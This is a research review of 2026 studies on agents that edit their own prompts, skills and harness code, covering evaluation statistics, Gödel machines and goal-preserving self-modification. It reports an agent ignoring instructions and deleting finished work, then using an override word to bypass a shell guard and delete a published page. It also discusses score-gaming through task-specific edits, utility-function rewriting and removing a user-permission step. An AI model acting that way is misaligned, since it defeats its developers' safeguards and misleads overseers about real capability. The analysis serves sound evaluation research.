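Transfer between models and tasks has mixed results as well. Zhou, Peng and colleagues moved nine learned skills to another model or benchmark, and only one did better there than the hand-written skill. GEPA and EvoSkill compared their transferred text with a basic prompt or no added skill, which are easier to beat. Some transfer failures are unavoidable, since a lesson about one app's interface is useless in another app, whether it is stored as text or code. The wording of a rule may also suit one model better than another. Code has a similar problem when it compensates for a weakness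 that the next model doesn't have.

### When the model doesn't obey

Better curation can't guarantee that the model will follow a rule, and even rare failures add up over a long run. Compliance can still be very high. In the business workflows, DeepSeek with the original skill made 56% of its changes in the same turn as another change. The learned skills told it to make changes one at a time, and the share fell to 0.3% or less.

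But a text edit can stop an agent from working if the harness has no guard against it, as happened with ACE. Its designers set a limit on the playbook's size but put it in the prompt as an instruction. *RIZZ* (2026) reports that the model ignored the instruction, and the playbook grew past 130,000 tokens despite a limit of 80,000. On another benchmark, the prompts eventually became too long for the model to accept, and the runs failed. The developers could enforce the limit with a few lines of code, written once, and the agent could go on editing only text.

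## Where the measured gains come from

When an agent can edit its prompts, notes and code, a higher score may come from the new code or the new text. It may also come from neither, if the search retried the same tasks until it found a way to pass them. Several experiments from 2026 help separate these explanations by testing parts of an improved harness on their own or by giving an unchanged agent the same number of attempts.

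### An improved harness, part by part

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of an improved harness one at a time. Their system, AHE, keeps each part in its own file. The text parts are the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), the tool descriptions, the skills and the long-term memory. The code parts are the tools and the middleware (hooks around model and tool calls). A settings file defines any sub-agents. The search starts from a harness with a short prompt and a shell tool.

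In each round, the agent attempts all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, twice. A second agent reads the logs and reports why each task failed or succeeded. A third agent, the editor, changes the harness. For every edit, it records the evidence, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break. The system checks these predictions in the next round and undoes edits that didn't work. All three agents run on GPT-5.4, so the gains can't come from a stronger model writing the edits.

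Ten rounds took about 32 hours. The success rate rose from 69.7% with the starting harness to 77.0% with the best version. Codex scored 71.9%, and ACE, which added its playbook to the same starting harness, scored 68.9%. Lin, Liu and colleagues then put each new part into the starting harness by itself:

| Harness | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 69.7% | 51.7% |
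| New memory only | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| New tools only | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| New middleware only | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| New system prompt only | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| Full AHE harness | 77.0% | 53.3% |

They conclude that the gain comes from the tools, middleware and memory, and not from the system prompt. However, the memory is a text file of 12 lessons, which the model reads just as it reads a prompt. It was the best single part, achieving 5.6 of the 7.3 points by itself. The system prompt, which did worst, contained 79 lines of general rules. The memory's advantage over the prompt may have more to do with how specific the advice was than with whether it was text or code.

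The smaller differences may also be due to chance. At every level of difficulty, the scores of the four single-part versions correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which suggests that each version attempted each task only once. If so, the middleware gained about two tasks and the system prompt lost about two. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, GPT-5.4 mini with this same starting harness averaged 59.4% over two runs in one experiment and 56.9% over two runs in another. The gain from memory, about five tasks, is less likely to be due to chance.

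The three parts that helped also gained a total of 11.1 points when tested separately, but the full harness gained only 7.3. On the hard tasks, the memory alone scored 10 points higher than the full harness. Lin, Liu and colleagues explain that the memory, middleware and system prompt all led the agent to check its work before finishing, so together they made it spend turns on repeated checks. The search didn't correct this because it optimized the overall score, and 55 of the 89 tasks were of medium difficulty.

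### What the editor foresaw

The editor's recorded predictions were much better at identifying which tasks its changes would fix than which they would break. Of the tasks it expected to fix, 33.7% started passing, and these made up 51.4% of all the tasks that were fixed. Over nine rounds, it predicted 43 regressions, of which 5 happened, and it missed 40 others.

Lin, Liu and colleagues compare the 33.7% with 6.5% for random guesses, making the editor about five times as good as chance. But their baseline appears to draw guesses from all 89 tasks, including those that already pass and so can't be fixed. With a success rate of about 73%, between 24 and 48 tasks had room to improve in a typical round. About six improved, so a random guess among those tasks would be right 12% to 24% of the time. The editor was 1.4 to 2.8 times as good as that. Even this smaller advantage is absent from the Darwin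 Gödel Machine's logs, where He found that edits fixed the failure that had prompted them no more often than they fixed other failures.

In one task, a code edit clearly worked after text had failed. The agent had to write a program that renders a scene and saves it as an image. In both attempts, it produced the right image, checked it, and then deleted it while tidying up, although its prompt already advised against destroying finished work. For the fifth round, the editor added a stricter prompt rule and a guard in the shell tool. After a successful final check, the tool now records the output files and blocks commands that would delete them. In both new attempts, the agent still tried to delete the image despite the stricter rule, and passed because the guard stopped it.

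The agent could override the first version of the guard by adding a special word to the command. In a later task, the agent did this and deleted a web page it had just put online. The editor then removed the override for finished output files.

Text edits also fixed some tasks. After the first round, the editor added eight general rules to the prompt, including rules to re-read the task's requirements and copy the evaluator's checks before finishing. In a database-recovery task, the agent had guessed the missing values from a pattern and checked only the number of rows. With the new rules, it re-read the task, recovered the real values and compared them with the requirements. It passed one of two attempts before the change and both attempts in every later round.

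### Extra attempts at the same tasks

AHE used the same 89 tasks to develop its edits and to measure its final score. Over ten rounds, the editor could learn from about 20 attempts at each task and from the test results.

Repeated attempts can raise a score even if the harness never changes. If an agent solves a task in 30% of its attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in five is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

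AHE's 77.0% is an average over single attempts, so this effect doesn't raise it directly. Lessons that apply only to the tasks in the test can still raise it.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* compares harness editing with plain repetition. Each method was allowed five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revision of the benchmark that repairs 28 of its 89 tasks. Two methods leave the harness unchanged. In parallel sampling, the agent makes five independent attempts, and in sequential refinement, it reads a summary of its last attempt before each new one. The other two methods edit the harness. Harness evolution uses AHE's loop to develop one harness for all the tasks, while harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task.

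The table gives averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the first column, the agent had no test results and had to choose or revise its answer by its own judgment. In the second, it received test results, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
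| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Editing the harness did no better than repeated attempts in either case. With test results, the evolved harness scored 69.7% in a single attempt, only 2.1 points above the starting harness. The budget excludes the writing of the edits, which slightly favours the methods that edit.

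However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to harness evolution. Developers evolve a harness once and can then use it on any number of tasks, whereas five attempts take five times as much compute on every task. Users also rarely have a test that can pick out the right answer. A lasting improvement should show up on new tasks, so the study used 45 tasks for the search, 10 to choose the best harness, and the remaining 34 to test it. The average score on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 didn't change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points. Doubling the budget for Opus didn't help.

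This experiment had only 34 test tasks, each worth about 3 points, so it could easily miss a small gain. A general gain of 7 points would probably have been visible across three models. But the experiment used a weaker version of AHE, with half as many rounds and one attempt per task in each round. It also left out the agents that study the framework's code and search the web for the methods of leading coding agents. The web search covers agents that do well on Terminal-Bench, so some of AHE's original gain may come from borrowed designs.

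AHE's own transfer tests are consistent with the result on new tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, its harness scored 75.6%, compared with 75.2% for the starting harness (a difference of two tasks in 500). On the original 89 tasks, it raised the scores of three models from other developers by 5.1 to 10.1 points. The improvements therefore carried over to new models much better than to new tasks. We would expect this if much of the harness's advantage came from knowledge of the original tasks, although the editor had instructions not to write task-specific solutions. Another explanation is that agents need different kinds of help on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

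On SWE-bench Verified, the new harness used 12% fewer tokens than the starting harness. ACE, whose playbook the model has to read on every call, used 29% more and scored 74.6%.

### What agents edit when they can edit anything

In the harness-evolution runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the editor usually began by adding rules to the system prompt and long-term memory that required the agent to produce the required files early, copy fragile data before changing it and re-read the task's constraints. When these rules stopped helping, the editor added middleware that counted the remaining turns, shortened long outputs or prevented the agent from finishing while required files were missing. It also corrected misleading tool instructions.

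In harness scaling, each task had its own harness, and most edits recorded facts about that task. On a task to count the tokens in a dataset, the agent failed at first because it joined two fields before counting. The editor told it to count them separately, then wrote the dataset's settings and column names into the prompt. The agent passed, but these notes are useless for any other task.

Code edits outnumbered text edits among AHE's successes. Lin, Liu and colleagues describe eight edits from the four rounds that set new best scores. Four changed the shell tool's code, two changed middleware and two changed the prompt (one of these also changed a tool description). The researchers chose rounds that went well, so the proportions may not hold for AHE's edits in general.

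The type of file also doesn't show why an edit worked. One of the middleware edits added code that looks for seven risky habits, such as checking only that a file exists, and warns the model about them. The warning first appeared at the end of a tool's output, where the agent often ignored it. The editor then moved it to the start of the next turn, and several previously failing tasks passed in the next round. The code controlled when the warning appeared, but the warning itself was text that the model still had to follow.

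Overall gains are hard to interpret when a system can edit everything. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three models improve their own harnesses on three benchmarks, and scores rose in all nine combinations. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, MiniMax M2.5 rose from 43.0% to 50.0% on the tasks whose logs it used and from 40.5% to 61.9% on the others. These percentages are consistent with 86 attempts in the first group and 42 in the second, which would mean an overall rise from 42.2% to 53.9%. The second group was not a fully independent test, because the system used it to decide which edits to keep.

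According to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, the edits for MiniMax encouraged the agent to create output files earlier, handle structured tool outputs more carefully and stop unproductive loops. Limiting loops may require code, but encouraging the agent to create files earlier may take only one sentence of prompt, even if that sentence is stored in a source file. The 11.7-point gain therefore can't be credited to code without checking each edit.

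Sorting edits by what they do avoids this problem. *BOXBOX* (2026) separates prompt rules and skills from tool functions, execution logic and fault repair, and puts review feedback in its own category. One edit to the guidance requires the agent to alternate between measuring the old and new versions of a program when an apparent speed-up is close to noise. Another changes the harness's execution logic to shorten the conversation after a certain number of messages.

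In the fault-repair example, the original harness raised an error whenever the shell closed, and the new code recovers the session instead. A prompt could include an instruction not to close the shell, but it couldn't change what the harness does when the shell closes. These examples show that faults in harness code occur in practice, but not how common they are.

### Games where new tools helped

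*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* has more encouraging results from games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays unfamiliar visual puzzles without any instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many levels it completes and on how many actions it needs compared with a human. The experiment used the 25 public games, a limit of 2,000 actions per game, and VISTA, a harness built for these puzzles:

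| What the agent could edit | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Memory notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory notes, skills, tools and hooks | 77.5 | 38.2 |

All three versions had the same limit on actions, so extra attempts don't explain the gains. The last two rows are close to a direct comparison of text with code, because the agent with memory notes could write only prose, while the other agent could also write programs.

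One game shows why programs helped. The player has to match small symbols that may be rotated or reflected. With memory notes only, GPT-5.6 Terra misjudged the size of the symbols, tried one combination after another, and completed one of six levels in 1,415 actions. With access to tools, it wrote a program that read the symbols exactly and compared them in every orientation, and then completed all six levels in 256 actions. The notes listed the failed combinations, but they couldn't correct the agent's misreading of the image.

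These programs were tools for the model to call, like scripts attached to skills, and did not change the harness itself. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 tools per game and used them 132 times, while GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 20 and used them 197 times. Hooks were rare, with Opus writing 0.2 per game and Terra almost none. The results strongly support letting agents write and keep programs, but they provide little evidence about letting agents rewrite the harness.

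The size of the gain also depends on a few games and on the model. For GPT-5.6 Terra, adding tools, skills and hooks raised the score by 12.3 points, but two games account for about 62% of that gain, and the score fell on eight of the 25 games. VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 games with the newer Claude Opus 5, although the original VISTA lets the agent edit only its memory notes. A more capable model may not need the additions on these games.

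Agents also wrote programs to play or manage a second set of games, five in total, including NetHack and a theme-park simulator. Each agent had 12 hours. It either worked on its program throughout or paused at intervals while another agent edited its harness. Editing the harness raised the average result from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. Most of the edits were to memory. Here text edits seem to have helped more than the working time lost to them would have.

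The study suggests that harness edits help more in games because the games are unfamiliar and give detailed feedback. On Terminal-Bench, a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks current models can solve.

### The model that writes an edit and the model that uses it

An edit's effect also depends on the model that uses it. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied writing updates and benefiting from them separately. They define Δ(f, e) as the change in the success rate of an agent running on model f when model e writes its updates. They measure how well e writes updates by the average Δ over three fixed agents, and how much f can benefit by the largest Δ over three fixed writers.

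The writers could change skills on two benchmarks, and skills, prompts and memories on a third. The tools and the rest of the harness stayed fixed. The agent attempted each task before the writer received any results from that task, so memorised answers couldn't raise the scores.

The choice of model as writer made little difference. The best and worst of the seven models were at most 3.1 points apart on any benchmark. On SkillsBench, which tests how well agents work with skills, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest gain, 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, the agent had failed to filter out certain events. Both models wrote a skill with the same sequence of steps, and either skill fixed the fault.

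The gains were small, so even a gap of a few points can matter. Qwen3-235B's updates raised the SkillsBench score by only 1.5 points, less than half as much as Qwen3.5-9B's did.

The choice of model that used the updates made a larger difference. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points, while the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Opus probably had less room to improve. Qwen3-32B had plenty, but it loaded the skills only 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models. When it did load a skill, it followed the instructions less closely as the task went on. These gains are somewhat inflated because taking the best of three writers also favors lucky results.

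Code could address part of the problem behind Qwen3-32B's low gain. A harness could load the relevant skill automatically, although the model would still have to follow it. A mid-tier model that reliably opens and follows skills might not need this change.

The finding that small models write updates about as well as large ones may not hold for code. GPT-5.6 Luna lowered its own score by repeatedly shortening its conversation history, and Shao and colleagues found that even large models wrote unreliable patches without special training. A poor suggestion in a skill may do little harm if the model ignores it, but faulty harness code runs every time.

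### How many failures lie in the code

Some of these experiments allow a rough estimate of how much code changes can add to the improvement from text edits. The table compares the gain from text alone with the gain when the agent also had new tools or harness code. The spreadsheet figures come from the four models that Shen and colleagues tested with SkillOpt-Lite.

| Test | Gain from text | Gain from text and code | Share of the gain that text missed |
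|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.4 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 23% |
| Spreadsheets, four models | 36.3 to 45.1 | 45.2 to 54.4 | 13% to 24% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.0 | 34.2 | 53% |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.8 | 17.1 | 72% |

The shares range from about an eighth to almost three quarters, so they don't support a general figure. The Terminal-Bench row uses the gain from AHE's memory alone as the text gain. That figure probably rests on a single run, and the memory came from a search that could also edit code. Harness access helped little on most of Shen and colleagues' other benchmarks, so a typical share may be lower. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, almost all of the new code was in tools that the model called, so the share that required a change to the harness's own program was much smaller than 53% or 72%.

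These shares also describe only the measured gains, so they don't show what fraction of all failures each kind of edit could fix. A better text edit might fix a failure that an earlier one didn't, and neither kind of edit can fix failures that occur because the model isn't capable enough. Some failures are also hard to assign to one layer. The agent that deleted its finished image had ignored its prompt, which looks like a fault in the model, but the repair was a change to the shell tool.

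Measuring the share directly would require running the comparison of text and code repairs outlined earlier on a random sample of failures. MOSS used four hand-picked tasks with no text-only comparison, and the Carnegie Mellon audit also used selected tasks, so neither can provide that measurement.

AHE's records could provide a first count of how often a prompt edit failed and a code edit then succeeded, as in the image task. For each edit, they list the failure behind it, the part of the harness that the editor changed and the tasks it predicted the edit would fix. The next round's results show whether those tasks passed. The editor also had instructions to try a different part of the harness if a failure persisted for two or more rounds. The count would cover only one agent and 89 tasks.

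## What would justify accepting a rewrite

The systems described so far accept their own edits on different grounds. AHE undoes an edit if the next round's results go against it, MOSS relies on a model's grades and a user's consent, and Xu's system keeps any edit that stays within its limits and passes a trial run. None of them can show that an edit will help on untried tasks. An older proposal for a self-rewriting program required a mathematical proof.

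### Rewriting only after a proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber set out the idea in *Gödel Machines*, which dates from 2003. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for solving problems and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, all of the starting code, the environment, and a utility function that gives the value of each outcome. It looks for new code together with a proof that the new code is worth having. The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that

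U(rewrite now) > U(keep searching),

where U is the total utility it can expect from that moment on.

The right-hand side makes this condition strict because searching longer might turn up a better rewrite, so the proof must show that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal. The Darwin Gödel Machine's tests can't guarantee this. A rewrite can replace any part of Schmidhuber's machine, including the proof searcher.

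The guarantee depends on the axioms. If they misdescribe the environment, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. It may also never find a proof. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber argues that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans won't find one either. But people rarely wait for a proof. An engineer who fixes a bug in how logs are truncated is usually right that the fix helps, even though they usually can't prove that it raises expected utility.

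For an agent built on a language model, almost all the axioms such a proof would need are missing. To prove that raising the limit on tool outputs from 10,000 to 40,000 characters helps, the axioms would have to imply how the model responds to longer text, how often users' tasks produce long outputs, and what a good answer is worth. They would also have to describe the users and any websites the agent visits. The model consists of billions of learned numbers with no specification of what they do, and developers who rent the model don't have access to those numbers.

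*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) adds that no program can decide, for every possible rewrite, whether it is an improvement. It may still be possible to prove that a particular rewrite is an improvement, and narrower claims are easier to prove. In the earlier example of two hooks in the wrong order, a programmer might prove that masking always finishes before logging starts, because that depends only on the harness code. This would not prove that the agent as a whole does better.

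### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Perfect axioms would not remove every difficulty. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) consider an agent that acts only when it can prove from its axioms, T, that the action meets its goal. To build a successor that uses the same rule and axioms, the agent must prove that the successor's actions will meet the goal too. It can't check them one by one, because a useful successor will choose actions the agent hasn't considered. It has to argue in general that the successor acts only if T proves the action meets the goal, that whatever T proves is true, and that the action therefore meets the goal.

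The trouble lies in the claim that whatever T proves is true. Write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

If T could prove □P → P for every statement P, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent T can't prove 0 = 1, so it can't prove that all its own theorems are true. The agent therefore can't approve the successor by this argument, even though the two reason equally well.

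One way around the obstacle is to give the parent stronger axioms than the successor. An agent that uses T plus the assumption that T's theorems are true can approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can approve only agents with still weaker axioms, so the axioms get weaker with each generation.

The obstacle does not rule out every rewrite. If the new code makes the same decisions as the old code but runs faster, the agent may be able to prove the two equivalent without proving that all of T's theorems are true. The obstacle also does not affect a system that accepts successors by testing them, because such a system does not rely on a proof that they are sound.

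### Which goals judge the rewrite

A Gödel machine judges each rewrite by its current utility function, which matters when a rewrite could change that function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent that can make such changes keeps its goals. The paper models changes to the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and to its utility function.

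Suppose a robot values each clean room at one point and expects to clean 100 rooms. It could rewrite its utility function so that doing nothing earns 1,000 points. If it judges the future by the utility function it will have then, it prefers 1,000 points to 100, so it rewrites itself and stops cleaning. Everitt and colleagues call this agent "hedonistic". An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present utility function but doesn't foresee that the rewrite will change its behaviour. It expects 100 clean rooms either way, so it has no reason to avoid the rewrite and may rewrite itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it foresees that it would clean no rooms after the rewrite, so it refuses.

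So the realistic agent can safely be allowed to rewrite itself, because it makes only changes that are at least as good by its original goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) similarly concludes that an agent never changes its utility function if it rewrites itself only for a strict gain by that function.

The theorem of Everitt and colleagues needs strong assumptions. The agent must have unlimited computing power, always find the best action and correctly predict what its rewritten self will do. The rewrite must also affect the world only through the agent's later actions. That assumption fails if someone offers to clean 500 rooms in return for the robot changing its goal, and a realistic robot could accept. The theorem also doesn't show that the original goal was a good one.

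Agents built on language models don't meet these assumptions. They often can't predict the effects of their own edits, as AHE's 40 unforeseen regressions showed. The theorem is still a useful guide to design, because it supports judging a candidate with the evaluator from before the edit. If a candidate can change its evaluator and is then scored by the changed version, the system is choosing as the hedonistic agent does.

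### The best of 20 candidates

Most systems write several candidates, test them and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose a system writes 20 candidates, each of which would solve exactly 50% of all tasks in the long run, so none is better than the others. Each attempts 50 tasks. The standard deviation of one score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.071,

or 7.1 points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate appears to solve

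50 + 1.87 × 7.1 ≈ 63%

of tasks. One candidate alone has only a 10% chance of scoring 60% or more, but there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 will.

The inflation grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of tasks. The table gives the average score of the best candidate when all of them are truly at 50%:

| Candidates | 50 tasks | 200 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
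| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 63% | 57% | 54% |
| 100 | 68% | 59% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 61% | 57% |

Testing the winner on new tasks that played no part in the choice corrects the inflation. Its expected score on them is 50%, because its luck on the first test doesn't carry over. The new score still varies by about 7 points with 50 tasks, or 3.5 with 200. If the system then runs all 20 candidates on the new tasks and picks again, the new winner's expected score is inflated again.

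Picking the top scorer helps when candidates differ in their true success rates. Suppose 20 candidates have true rates that vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each is tested on 50 tasks. The top score would average about 66%, and the true rate of the candidate that earned it would average about 55%. Picking that candidate gains about 5 points over a random pick, but its score overstates its true rate by about 11.

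Real candidates also share a model and attempt the same tasks, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the inflation. An editor that has read the logs of the test tasks can introduce another, potentially worse bias by writing the tasks' details into the harness, as happened when each task had its own harness. Testing on fresh tasks corrects for both biases, but not for a faulty scorer or for tasks that differ from what users need.

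### An adoption rule with a known error rate

After a fresh test, someone still has to decide how large a gain is enough. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for this decision. The rule addresses a weakness in the test used by MOSS, a system that seven of the nine researchers also worked on. That test used only failed tasks, so it could not detect harm to tasks the agent already did well.

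Let Z be the share of runs in which the current agent fails. Let L be the change in the overall success rate that comes from tasks it fails. Let D be the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks it gets right. (A task that the agent fails 30% of the time counts 30% towards the first group and 70% towards the second.) If every change in the second group might be a loss, then

gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)D.

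Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks, and an edit raises its success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. Then L = 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06. If D is 0.05, the overall gain is at least 0.06 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

In practice, L, D and Z are all estimates. The rule therefore sets a minimum τ for the estimate of L and a maximum δ for the estimate of D, and also requires that

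τ − ε_L − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0,

where Ẑ is the estimated failure rate and each ε is a margin of error. With τ = 0.06, δ = 0.05 and margins of 0.01, the left side is about 0.007, so the edit in the example can pass. With margins of 0.02, it is about −0.010, and the system has to reject the same edit.

The left side is also the rule's lower bound on the edit's true gain. At each step, the chance of adopting an edit whose true gain is below this bound is at most β, a limit that the designers can calculate in advance. These limits add up over a run. If β is 0.1% at each of 50 steps, they sum to 5%, so there is at least a 95% chance that the total improvement is no less than the sum of the lower bounds.

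β limits the chance that each attempt ends in a bad adoption, but the share of adopted edits that are bad can be much higher. With β at 1%, 1,000 attempts could lead to up to 10 bad adoptions on average. If the system adopted only 20 edits in all, half of them could be bad.

### What the guarantee requires

The scoring rule and the mix of tasks must stay the same, and the mix must not depend on the agent. This condition fails if users give the agent harder work as it improves, though Cai and colleagues derive corrections for some such changes. If a model does the scoring, its version, prompt and settings must not change.

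The failures that led to an edit can't also be used as evidence for it, so the system freezes the candidate before collecting the failed tasks used to evaluate it. It then does new runs of both the old and new agents on every evaluation task, which avoids the bias in MOSS's comparison with stored transcripts. After adopting an edit, it has to collect new reference data, because the old records describe an agent that is no longer in use.

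Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average score. If the score can differ from what users want by up to e on any output, the guaranteed gain falls by 2e, so a guaranteed gain of 3 points no longer ensures any improvement for users if the score can be off by 2. A D of 0.05 would also allow the agent to lose half its success rate on a tenth of the retained tasks, or to fail completely on a twentieth of them. A stricter version of the rule protects every group of tasks above a chosen size, but it needs more data. Protecting every group that makes up at least 5% of the retained tasks takes about 20 times as many tasks in the worst case.

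The basic version is already expensive. To estimate one agent's success rate on one task to within 5 points, with a 0.1% chance of error, the formula in the paper requires

ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 1,520 runs.

With two agents and 100 tasks, that is 304,000 runs. Even then, the rule would subtract at least 10 points for possible losses on retained tasks, because the 5-point margin applies to both agents. It would therefore reject most of the gains reported for the systems in earlier sections. The formula assumes the worst case for every task. A method that pools information across tasks could need far fewer runs, though small gains would still be harder to confirm than large ones.

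This gets worse as the agent improves. Suppose it succeeds 95% of the time, δ is 0.05 and the combined margin of error is 0.04. The rule can confirm an improvement only if the current success rate is below

1 − 0.05 × 0.95 − 0.04 ≈ 0.91,

so it would reject every edit to this agent, including good ones. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that subtracts only the losses measured for the particular candidate, not the full allowance δ. It can confirm gains beyond this ceiling, but the cost keeps rising. They prove that, for a fixed failure rate, the minimum number of runs in the worst case at least doubles when the remaining gap to a perfect score halves.

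They also ran an experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems, in which three procedures each wrote 96 harness edits. The original validation passed only 2 of the 288 edits. When the researchers later tested the edits on separate tasks, about a third met the target for L and D, including the 2 that had passed. One rejected edit had an estimated L of 0.146 on its 48 validation tasks, well above the required 0.05, but the lower end of its confidence interval was 0.038. Further runs on the separate tasks supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points for that edit.

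The experiment illustrates how caution can stop progress, but it is weak evidence for the guarantee. Its target allowed D to be as high as 0.50. By the formula above, an edit that barely met this target would be guaranteed to help only if the agent failed more than 90% of the time.

### When edits outgrow the evidence

Repeated edits can also change how well the agent learns from later feedback. Wang, Dorchen and Jin called this problem the utility–learning tension in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) and returned to it in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026). An edit that raises the score now may enlarge the range of patterns the agent can represent, which learning theory calls its capacity. An agent with more capacity can fit the same feedback in more ways, many of which will be wrong on new tasks.

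Suppose an agent can add a note to its memory after each failure. If it has room for only 10 notes, it has to find lessons that cover many tasks, but with room for 10,000 it can store the answer to every task it has met. Each new note raises the score on those tasks, so a system that accepts any edit that raises the score will accept all of them. The agent ends up scoring perfectly on old tasks but does no better than before on new ones.

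According to Wang and colleagues, guarantees can hold for any distribution of tasks only if the capacity the agent can reach through its edits has a fixed limit. Beyond that limit, a correction might change the agent's behaviour only in the cases it covered. The remedy in the 2025 paper combines validation with a cap on capacity. Xu's limit on added lines is a rough cap of this kind.

An agent can still generalise without the guarantee. Large neural networks often do well on new examples even though they have enough capacity to memorise much of their training data. A fresh test would also expose the agent with 10,000 notes immediately. The tension is most serious when feedback is so scarce that the system uses all of it to write edits and has none left to test them.

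### Whether a larger editable surface needs more evidence

A standard formula shows how many test tasks a system needs when it compares several candidates. To measure the success rates of N candidates to within ε, with a chance β that any of them is further off, it is enough to have

m = ln(2N/β) / (2ε²)

independent tasks. The table uses a margin of 5 points and a 5% chance of error:

| What the same tasks have to judge | Tasks needed |
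|---|---|
| One candidate, fixed in advance | 738 |
| The best of 20 | 1,337 |
| The best of 1,000 | 2,120 |
| 20 rounds, where the editor learns only "accepted" or "rejected" | 3,510 |
| Any possible edit of 125 characters | about 139,000 |

If the system settles on one candidate before testing it on fresh tasks, N is 1, and the formula doesn't depend on how much the system can edit. Measuring the agent's average success rate takes 738 tasks whether the edit changed one word of a prompt or replaced the whole loop.

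The surface matters when the editor has read the logs of the tasks used to judge its work, because it could then tailor any edit it can write to those tasks. At 8 bits per character, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible edits of 125 characters, which gives the figure in the last row. That figure is far too pessimistic, because almost all of those edits are gibberish. But the count is the same for prompts and code, so on this measure an edit's length matters more than its type. Prompts may still need less evidence in practice, since a model will respond to many differently worded prompts in the same way.

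The row for 20 rounds is more encouraging. A test set can serve many rounds if the editor learns only whether each rewrite was accepted or rejected, because twenty such answers can lead it along at most 2²⁰ different paths. Using a separate set of 738 tasks for each of the 20 rounds would require 14,760 tasks.

A harness edit often needs broader evidence than a text edit, because it can change more of the agent's behaviour at once. A skill for filling in PDF forms mainly affects the tasks that load it, so a test can concentrate on those. A change to the rule for compacting conversations affects every long run, so a test has to cover more kinds of work. Measuring ten kinds of work separately, each to within 5 points, takes ten times as many tasks as measuring the overall average that precisely. An agent that can edit its harness but only rewords one skill needs no more evidence than an agent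 that can edit only skills.

Scores may not show all the damage a rewrite does. For example, deleting a step that asks for the user's permission could make an agent faster and raise its score.

### Accepting edits without benchmark scores

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed benchmark scores from the search. Schmidhuber, who invented the Gödel machine, also worked on this system, which requires neither a proof nor a score.

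In each round of the ELITE system, a model reads the agent's source code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a weakness it found. It builds each improvement into a separate copy of the original agent, called the parent. Scripts then check that each copy compiles and loads, and that the edit stayed within the permitted files. The model reads summaries of the copies that pass, studies the code of a few, and writes a new version of the parent that combines the changes that work well together. Stricter scripts run this version through short simulated sessions and check, for example, that every tool call gets a matching result. If the new version fails, the parent stays in place.

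In one round, one copy could report a command's exit code, which signals success or failure, but it timed out on large outputs. Another copy could read large outputs but didn't report the exit code. The combined version returned all 100,000 lines of a test output with the correct exit code. A benchmark might have ranked one copy above the other, but it wouldn't have shown that the two changes should be combined.

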